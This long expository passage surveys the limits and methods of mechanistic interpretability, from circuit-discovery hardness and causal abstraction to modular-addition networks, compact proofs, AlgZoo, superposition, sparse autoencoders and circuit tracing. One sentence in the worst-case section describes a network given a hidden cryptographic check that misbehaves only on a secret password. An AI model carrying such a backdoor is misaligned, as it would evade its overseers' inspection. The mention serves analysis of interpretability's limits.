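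But a large count doesn't prove that a search is hard. There are about 3 × 10^614 ways to order 300 names, yet a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly because it doesn't have to try the orders one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether the search for circuits has a similar shortcut. They studied multilayer perceptrons, the plain kind of network used for XOR. For many kinds of circuit, including the smallest one that gives the right output by itself, they proved that no fast method works for every network. Their proofs rely on the assumption, shared by most computer scientists, that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems. Many of the searches stay hard even when some measure of the network or circuit is small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

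They also showed that some less ambitious questions are easy, such as how to find a circuit that works and contains at least one component it can't do without. A researcher can list the 300 components in any order and keep only the first k. The network works with k = 300 and presumably fails with k = 0, so at some point in between, adding one component makes it work. Testing k = 150, then 75 or 225, and halving the gap each time finds such a component in at most nine tests. The resulting circuit may still contain many components it doesn't need, but the researcher has identified one that it does.

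An explanation with a few unnecessary components may be good enough, so the difficulty of finding the smallest circuit may not be a major obstacle. That difficulty would matter more to someone who wanted a guarantee that nothing relevant was missing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

Circuits are also only one kind of explanation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 1990s work on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one item at a time. Researchers sorted the networks' activations into a set of states and described the whole computation as moves from one state to another. A proof that circuits are hard to find doesn't automatically apply to descriptions like these.

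### The compression argument

If every complete description of a network is nearly as long as its weights, no method can find a short explanation that is also complete. This is close to true by definition, so the dispute is over whether real networks are like this and whether explanations have to be complete.

Most files can't be compressed. There are 2^N files of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter files, so any method that shortened them all would turn two of them into the same file. Fewer than one file in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

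In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) used this count to argue that a superintelligent system will make some decisions that have no explanation both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He imagined a network that approves or refuses loans using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and weight would be a copy of the model, while one that mentioned only the top two facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. He concluded that an explanation has to be a lossless compression of the model and its data, which is impossible in some cases by the same count. A system could make only decisions it can explain, but he thought its decisions would then be worse.

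The count covers all possible files, nearly all of which are random noise, but trained weights are not a random sample of them. Engineers routinely store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and lose only a little quality, which would shrink Qwen3-32B from about 64 gigabytes to 16. That is still far too much for anyone to read, but it shows that the original weights contain unnecessary detail. It is also impossible to prove that a particular large file has no short description. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any fixed set of axioms can prove this only up to a certain length. Nobody could therefore prove that a large network is its own shortest explanation, as Gyges suggested it might be.

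The loan example also conflates explaining a decision with describing the whole model. Suppose the network adds up a score and refuses anyone below zero. If an applicant's income contributes −60 and the other 99 facts can never add more than 50 in total, then "the income was too low" is a completely accurate explanation of the refusal, because the other facts couldn't have changed the result. The count doesn't rule out short explanations like this, though many decisions may not have one, and finding one can be hard.

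A short description of a network can also fail to explain how it works. Suppose a one-page program uses a fixed random seed to generate addition problems and train a network on them. On a computer that repeats its arithmetic exactly, the program determines every weight, so it is a lossless compression of the network. But someone who read the program would still not know how the trained network adds.

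Yampolskiy also claims that people couldn't completely understand some explanations even if they had them. He treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was right. For example, a forced checkmate in 12 moves proves that a chess program was right to give up its queen. Such proofs can be too long for anyone to follow. He notes that rewriting a network as a huge tree of "if" statements would make it readable but not understandable. This is plausible, but his attempt to locate the limit is weaker. He predicts a barrier at concepts that need an IQ above 250, because nobody has tested that high, but this assumes that each concept has a minimum IQ. He also requires explanations to be 100% accurate, a standard that hardly any explanation in the natural sciences meets.

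Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has expressed a similar doubt. In a talk from October 2024, quoted by the Spanish technology site Xataka, he said that he didn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, though they might find interesting clues. He put more hope in getting AI systems to reach their answers by a process that people can break down into interpretable parts. He doesn't give those reasons in the quoted remarks, so his doubt is an expert's judgement rather than a mathematical result.

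### Many explanations for one network

A network can also have too many explanations, as does the tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a broader result about causal abstraction, a common standard for deciding whether a network carries out a given algorithm.

Causal abstraction requires a network to match an algorithm's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. The researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that locates the result of each step in the network's activations. One task that Sutter and colleagues used takes four items and outputs "yes" if the first two and the last two both match, or if neither pair does. To test an algorithm that starts by comparing the first pair, the researcher runs the network on an input where both pairs match, then on one where the first pair doesn't.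 The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold the result of that comparison from the second run into the first. If the network works like the algorithm, the first run's output should change from "yes" to "no". The success rate over many such swaps measures how well the algorithm fits.

The theorem concerns maps that can be any reversible function, however complicated. With such maps, every algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network passes the test perfectly. The proof makes five assumptions:

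- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for language models, though the one about outputs may not hold exactly.

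The theorem holds because a map this powerful can run the algorithm itself. The activations identify the input, so the map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and then choose activations that make the network give the required answer. This works regardless of the method the network itself uses.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps by training them, even for networks that couldn't do the task. In the matching task, a complicated map fitted an algorithm to a network with random weights over 80% of the time. They then tested maps on Pythia, a family of small language models, using a task about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned to do this, but complicated maps also fitted an algorithm for the task to the two smaller models that hadn't.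 Such maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

These maps also worked on test examples that Sutter and colleagues had held back, so the problem isn't just that the maps memorised the training examples. But the theorem only covers whether a map exists, and doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which means looking for each result along fixed directions in the activations. With linear maps, the algorithm for the name task fitted the 410-million-weight model nearly perfectly only at the end of training, and the fit improved roughly as the model got better at the task, as it should in a useful test. But the test assumes that networks store information linearly. If networks sometimes store it in other ways, the test will miss real algorithms.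 Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

The assumption that networks store the steps of an algorithm linearly has some support. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, as of 2025 nobody had found a pretrained large language model that held such a step in a non-linear form. But small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols use a clearly non-linear code, so the assumption isn't true of all networks. An explanation that passes the test with a linear map is therefore evidence about a network only to the extent that the assumption holds for it.

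### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness proofs are about worst cases. They show that no fast method works for every network, often by translating a known hard problem into a network's weights. Someone could also build a cryptographic check into a network so that it misbehaves only when the input contains a secret password. Finding the password from the weights would then be as hard as breaking the cryptography.

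Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a check like that. A nearly correct password would have no effect on the loss, so the training program would have no direction in which to move the weights. Training makes many small improvements on data full of regularities, such as grammar, common phrases and sums, which is a reason to expect trained networks to be more orderly than the worst case. Some evidence for this comes from the ACAS Xu proofs and from the Pythia experiments, in which simpler and simpler maps were enough as training went on. Researchers have also proved properties of particular small networks from their weights.

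This doesn't show that a network with 32 billion weights is easy to explain. Most of the evidence comes from much smaller networks, and the data are only partly regular. If a model could give the birthdays of a million people, it would have to store about 8.5 bits for each, or roughly a megabyte in all, and an explanation would have to include all of that data to predict every answer. But people could understand the model quite well if they knew that it looked up birthdays in a table and how the lookup worked. The compression argument is strongest if the network's method, and not just its stock of facts, has no short description. Nobody has shown whether this is true of a real language model.

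### A scientific theory of training

A science can also predict a great deal about a system that nobody can describe in full. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory of neural networks is starting to appear. They call it learning mechanics because it treats training as weights moving under forces, much as physics treats the movement of objects. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers know the equations of training and can record every quantity in them.

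They point to five kinds of evidence: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limits such as infinitely wide networks, simple laws found by experiment, a better understanding of training settings such as step size, and patterns that recur across different networks and tasks. This work mostly tries to predict averages accurately and leaves aside the kind of worst cases discussed above.

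One solvable kind is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no relu. The smallest example computes y = w1 × w2 × x. Suppose the right answer is always y = x, so the product of the weights should be 1, and both weights start at 0.01. The slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so very little happens while both are tiny. If the input is 1, the loss is half the squared error and the steps are very small, the product at time t is:

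w1 × w2 = 1 / (1 + 9999e^(−2t))

Here t is the number of steps times the step size. The product starts at 0.0001, is still only 0.04 at t = 3, and reaches 0.94 at t = 6. The formula predicts little progress for a long time, then rapid improvement. Nobody could learn this about training from the finished network, which just multiplies its input by 1.

Scaling laws are the best-known laws found by experiment. They relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used. A typical form is:

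loss = E + A / N^α

A scaling law predicts a model's loss as E + A/N^α, where N is the number of weights, E is a floor that no model of this kind gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to small models. Suppose the loss is 1.0 above the floor with 10 million weights, 0.5 above with 100 million and 0.25 above with a billion. Each tenfold increase in size halves the excess, so α is about 0.3, and the law predicts an excess of 0.125 for 10 billion weights. A company can make this prediction before it pays to train the largest model, and without knowing how any of these models works.

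The prediction is for a single average over a huge amount of text. Two models can have the same loss even if one has memorised some sums and the other has learned to add. The average also hides rare behaviour. If a disastrous error on one token in a billion added 20 to the loss on that token, the average would rise by only 0.00000002, so a law could be accurate to several decimal places without revealing the failure.

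Simon and colleagues call current understanding primitive and say that theory plays little part in the everyday training of networks. They list predicting scaling laws, rather than measuring them, as an open problem. They also say the theory shouldn't try to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be of little use. They hope the theory will provide a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and they compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology.

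## Small networks explained down to their weights

Small networks that learn modular addition are a favourite subject of researchers in mechanistic interpretability. Modular addition is how people add hours on a clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1 because the count starts again after 12. Researchers can check every possible input, and mathematicians have understood the task for centuries. Researchers have explained these networks more completely than any other trained networks, except possibly some even smaller ones, but they have had to correct their explanations more than once.

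### How a transformer adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It has 512 neurons and, going by its dimensions, roughly 227,000 weights. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest for thousands of passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, it began to get nearly all of the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

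Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For addition modulo p, it works as follows:

1. It turns the number a into two waves, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b. The whole number k, the frequency, says how many times the positions go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p.
2. It combines the waves to get the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p.
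3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The second step relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1. Neighbouring numbers are then 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, apart. The number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum. That point is at 51.4 degrees, which is the position of the number 1, and 8 is indeed 1 modulo 7. The scores are:

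| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

One frequency is enough for 7 numbers, but 113 numbers sit much closer together on the circle. With k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could push a neighbour's score above the right answer's. The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

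### What the checks established

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights. The table that turns numbers into activations contains only six frequencies of significant strength, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores can be built almost entirely from ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Leaving out everything else changes those weights by less than 0.55%.

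A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When the researchers replaced those neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten patterns from the neurons' output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

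The improvement in the loss is good evidence that the network gets its answers from the waves. But the explanation isn't an exact description, because an exact one would leave the loss unchanged. The formulas describe a slightly cleaner network than the one training produced, and 79 neurons fit them less well.

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training. They tested how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well they did without them. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the wave method up to about pass 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, as training removed the memorised answers, so accuracy alone would not have shown the method forming.

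This took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues point out that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. They showed which waves go into the layer of ReLU neurons and which come out, but did not explain how the layer turns the input waves into the output waves.

### Clocks and pizzas

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply one wave by another. A transformer can do this with attention, which multiplies activations. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention in some of these networks so that it treated both numbers equally. Those networks had no obvious way to multiply but still learned the task.

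Zhong and colleagues called the original method the clock and proposed another, the pizza. In the pizza method, the network takes the midpoint between the two positions on the circle, which only requires addition. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.27), at an angle of 205.7 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 411.4 degrees, the same direction as 51.4 degrees, which is the position of 1. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two relu neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

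The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, so the pizza method gives different scores:

score for c = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. With k = 1, the clock method gives the right answer a lead of 0.38 over its neighbours for all three sums. The pizza method gives it a lead of 0.38 for 4 + 4, 0.23 for 3 + 5 and 0.08 for 2 + 6. If two numbers were exactly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint would be at the centre and contain no information about the sum.

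Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference by reducing a network with fixed attention to a single circle and comparing its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. A network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get every sum right, and its accuracy with a single circle didn't depend on how far apart the two numbers were.

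Many of the networks used neither method in a recognisable form. By Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyse later. Circles may be more common in the networks that researchers have chosen to explain than in all the networks that can do the task, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

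### Neurons as rectangles

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the neurons double the angle by running them on every possible input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected that a complete table of a layer's inputs and outputs doesn't explain the layer, because the table is no shorter than the behaviour it describes. Their own explanation of why the neurons' weights would double an angle uses a method that students learn for measuring the area under a curve.

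In a network with fixed attention, each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, at some angle φ, and its output weights form a wave shifted by almost exactly twice that angle. Adding up the neurons is like dividing the area under a curve into thin rectangles, with one neuron for each rectangle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value. Writing s for πk(a + b)/p and u for 2πkc/p, it is:

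∫ relu(cos(s + φ)) × cos(u + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − u), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is two-thirds of the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). When a + b = c = 0, the exact area is 0.667. Twelve evenly spaced neurons would give 0.715, and 24 would give 0.678, so a few dozen neurons per frequency can approximate the area quite accurately.

Yip and colleagues found the doubled angles in trained weights, with the neurons spread roughly evenly around the circle. The results held in 150 more transformers. They also used the integral to prove limits on the layer's error without trying every input. They found an additional role for circles with twice the main frequencies. Two numbers half a turn apart on a main circle are a full turn apart on the circle with twice its frequency, so they land in the same place there, and this second circle makes up for the pizza method's weakness. Zhong and colleagues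 had noticed these extra circles but thought they contributed little to the final answers.

This filled the gap in the explanation of networks with fixed attention. It would also apply to the network that Nanda and colleagues studied if that network really uses the pizza method. Two later papers suggest that the network does something very similar.

### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, the remainders left when a number from 0 to 34 is divided by 5 and by 7 are enough to identify it. In a network, each group of neurons with the same frequency raises the scores of a set of evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer is in every group's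 set. In one pizza network for addition modulo 59, a group with frequency 15 raised the scores of answers about 4 apart.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks. They grouped together neurons with the same frequency and examined the totals those neurons compute before applying relu. In networks with either fixed or ordinary attention, the totals formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. They found this disc even in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock method. They concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

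If they are right, the first explanation was right about the circles, the frequencies and the final scores, but wrong about how the network combines its two inputs. The original checks could easily have missed this error, because they mostly tested which waves the neurons output, and both methods produce waves of a + b. Zhong and colleagues did measure real differences between their two kinds of network, so the disagreement is partly about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports a similar case in 30 recurrent networks. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest circuit that passed a swapping test had two components in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one.

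A related dispute concerns groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. The possible shuffles of a pack of cards form a group, and so do the numbers modulo 113 under addition. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda claimed that networks use the same general method for all groups. In their account, the network represents each operation as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, a and b. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the score in the clock method.

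Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, gave a different explanation of networks that combine shuffles. A coset is a set such as "all shuffles that put card 2 on top". With three cards, knowing that card 2 ends up on top and card 3 at the bottom is enough to identify the whole shuffle. A network can therefore find the combined shuffle by computing which cosets that shuffle belongs to, without multiplying matrices. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a group's matrices and its cosets are mathematically related, so evidence for one often looks like evidence for the other. Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed an account that unifies them, and argued that an explanation should be detailed enough to support a proof about the network.

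### Explanations as proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to score explanations of a network. An explanation is good if it leads to a short proof that the network's accuracy is at least some level, and if that level is close to the true accuracy. Both conditions are necessary. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is extremely long and doesn't explain how the network works. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but equally uninformative.

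Researchers studied 151 small transformers, each with one layer and no block of neurons, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, these networks were right 99.92% of the time. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4. Given 30, 30, 30 and 31, a network therefore puts about 53% of its attention on the 31, slightly more than on the three 30s combined.

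To turn the sentence into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. Wherever the explanation didn't cover some part of the network, the program had to assume the worst about that part. This is a harsher form of ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component with whatever would do the most harm. They tried 102 strategies, which include these:

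| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% | About 1 billion |
| Separate the network into three paths and check each | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Also use how attention favours large numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the result | About 2 million | 34.9% | About 8,000 |

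The last column roughly counts how much of the network's behaviour a proof has to treat as arbitrary. Shorter proofs required more understanding and left less unexplained, but their guarantees were weaker. The second strategy works very well, since its proof is about four million times shorter than the first and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is less satisfying. A person who knows that the network attends to large numbers and copies them would probably say that they understand it, but a proof based on that understanding guarantees only 70% accuracy for a network that is almost always right.

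Much of the loss comes from small errors. The real weights follow the simple description only approximately, and the differences look like noise. Suppose a network has 100 leftover terms, each adding or subtracting 0.01 at random. Their total will usually be about 0.1 in size, but a proof has to allow for them all having the same sign, which would make it 1. In one set of proofs, using a cruder limit on the leftover terms in a single path reduced the guarantee from 63% to almost zero. Gross and colleagues consider the build-up of such errors a key obstacle to short proofs, and larger networks have many more places where it can happen.

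A researcher who only wants to predict typical behaviour can ignore such unlucky combinations of errors, but they may be the cases that matter to someone who needs a guarantee.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, introduced *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge. Its recurrent networks and transformers have between 8 and 1,408 weights, so even the largest is less than a hundredth the size of the network that adds modulo 113. ARC argues that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. Some work falls between the two, such as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which partly explains how a recurrent network plans its moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

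The family that ARC has studied most reads a list of numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second-largest. ARC's results for three of these networks differ sharply:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

ARC's standard is related to the one behind compact proofs but doesn't require a guarantee. An explanation has to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC then compares this estimate with one from simple sampling. Running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random lists, for example, would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A good explanation should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computing.

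A second, stricter test measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. It counts every fact about the weights that the explanation assumes without deriving, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits that training used to select the weights.

The 10-weight network passes both tests. In an idealised version that ARC built by hand, after the network reads x0 and then x1, one of its two hidden neurons holds relu(x1 − x0) and the other holds relu(x0 − x1), so whichever is above zero shows which number is larger. The trained network does nearly the same, but in some cases it weighs the two numbers slightly unequally, by about 1 part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated that the network should make about one error in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured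 rate. The explanation used about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between them, and 22 for the near-equality in two regions. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the number of bits that training used.

That analysis went through every combination of active and inactive neurons, which soon becomes impossible as the list gets longer. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. Its method performed about as well as sampling, but ARC is less sure that it fully understands the result.

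ARC could explain 5 of the 16 hidden neurons in the 432-weight network. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far, with one holding the previous maximum and the other holding how much the latest number exceeds it. After the network reads 3, 1 and 5, they hold 3 and 2, which add up to the new maximum, 5. The other three neurons compare the latest number with the largest of a selection of the numbers read so far. Most of the remaining 11 have many strong connections, so ARC couldn't isolate their roles in the same way.

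ARC also used these ideas to design a network by hand that is 99% accurate, which is more accurate than the trained one. But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons, while the trained one has 16, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to any of the handmade ones. So knowing a good way to do the task wasn't enough to show how the trained network does it. Readers who took up the challenge have since described more of the network, including four neurons whose activations closely follow the largest and second-largest numbers so far. Their early accounts didn't include an estimate of the accuracy that met ARC's standard.

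ARC says that matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major research breakthrough. It regards fully understanding the small networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, since language models can easily do the same tasks. Its long-term plan is to find an algorithm that produces the estimates automatically. ARC calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability, because the algorithm could correctly estimate how often a network fails without giving anyone an explanation of how the network works.

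## Large models dissected into features and circuits

ARC could explain only 5 of the 16 neurons in a network of 432 weights. A language model has far too many neurons for anyone to study one at a time, and most of them don't have a single role. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several inputs that seem unrelated. Many researchers therefore look for features in combinations of neurons, then trace how those features lead to an answer.

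### Three features in two neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons and must keep track of three features, each of which is either on or off. It can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

| Feature that is on | First neuron | Second neuron |
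|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If several features are on, the two activations are the sum of their rows. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the products. When only A is on, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A relu then turns the negative numbers into zero, which leaves the correct answer, (1, 0, 0).

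The method fails when A and B are both on. The activations are then 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings after the relu are (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If all three features are on, they cancel out and both activations are zero, the same as when no features are on.

Overlap works well only if features are rarely active at the same time. If three independent features are each active 1% of the time, about 1% of the inputs that activate any of them activate more than one. If each is active half the time, the share rises to 57%. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced this approach, trained small ReLU networks on artificial data and found that they stored more features as the features became rarer.

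The trained networks arranged their features in regular shapes, such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers suspected that this was partly a quirk of their simple model, and later work supports this. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a different training objective can produce one large block of overlapping features, and features that tend to occur together can form clusters or loops.

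A larger layer can hold far more features than it has neurons, as long as few are active at once. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the triangle, so one active feature barely disturbs the reading of another. Even 100 active features together typically disturb it by only about 0.3.

Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than overlap. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for only the first kind, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for the first two kinds, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore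 favours the neuron that mixes two kinds of text, even though the model isn't storing more features than it has neurons. After several attempts to prevent such mixing during training, the group instead looked for the features once training was finished.

### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is a list of activations, it looks for:

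x ≈ b + f1 d1 + f2 d2 + f3 d3 + …

Here b is a constant list, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder computes all the strengths in one step, by multiplying x − b by a table of weights, adding constants and applying relu. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations, x, and the rewritten version, x̂, so it penalizes an inaccurate copy. The second term adds up the strengths of the active features, so it penalizes using many of them, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The autoencoder would use no features if it were trained on the second term alone. If it were trained on the first alone, it could use thousands at once, which would be no easier to read than the neurons.

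In the two-neuron network, the second term favours the right dictionary. When B is on, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary that contains the directions of A, B and C needs one feature at strength 1. A dictionary made of each neuron's positive and negative directions needs two features, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, so the first has the lower loss because its total strength is smaller.

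The same term also makes the autoencoder understate how active a feature is. If λ is 0.2 and a feature's true strength is 1, reproducing it exactly gives a loss of 0.2, while reproducing it at strength 0.9 gives a lower loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. Many later autoencoders, including ones that Leo Gao and colleagues trained in 2024, replace the term with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once.

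Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers mostly studied one with 4,096. They wanted people to be able to describe when each feature is active, and changes to a feature to have effects that fit the description. They also wanted the features to account for a large share of what the layer does. They couldn't find a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder was meeting these aims.

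A more powerful method could find features that the network can't use. When A and B are both on in the two-neuron network, a search for the smallest set of strengths would recover the correct answer, (1, 1, 0), even though the network's relu gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). Bricken and colleagues chose a simple autoencoder partly to avoid this, since its single step resembles one of the network's layers. Sutter and colleagues had a similar problem with maps complicated enough to run an algorithm themselves.

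### A replacement model for one prompt

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. To trace those steps, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's blocks of neurons with a transcoder. A transcoder imitates a layer's computation by reading its input and predicting its output, whereas an autoencoder copies the layer's activations. In the paper's version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the neuron blocks in that layer and every later layer. The largest transcoder the team trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released by Anthropic in October 2024, has 30 million features.

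The researchers call the result a replacement model. For a research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly difficult, because they included only cases where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, the researchers make the replacement match the original exactly:

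1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which are the numbers that set how much each token draws on each earlier one.
2. They fix those patterns in the replacement model, along with the numbers the original used to rescale its activations.
3. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. If a block's real output is 1.0 and the features produce 0.8, the error term is 0.2.

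Every output then matches the original, but only because the researchers have added the missing amounts, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

Once the attention patterns are fixed, one feature's contribution to another is simply its own activation multiplied by the weight between them, and a feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. An attribution graph shows the contributions as arrows between tokens, features, error terms and possible outputs. Arrows lead out of the error terms but not into them, because nothing in the replacement model explains the errors. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential ones. The researchers then label the remaining features, mainly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

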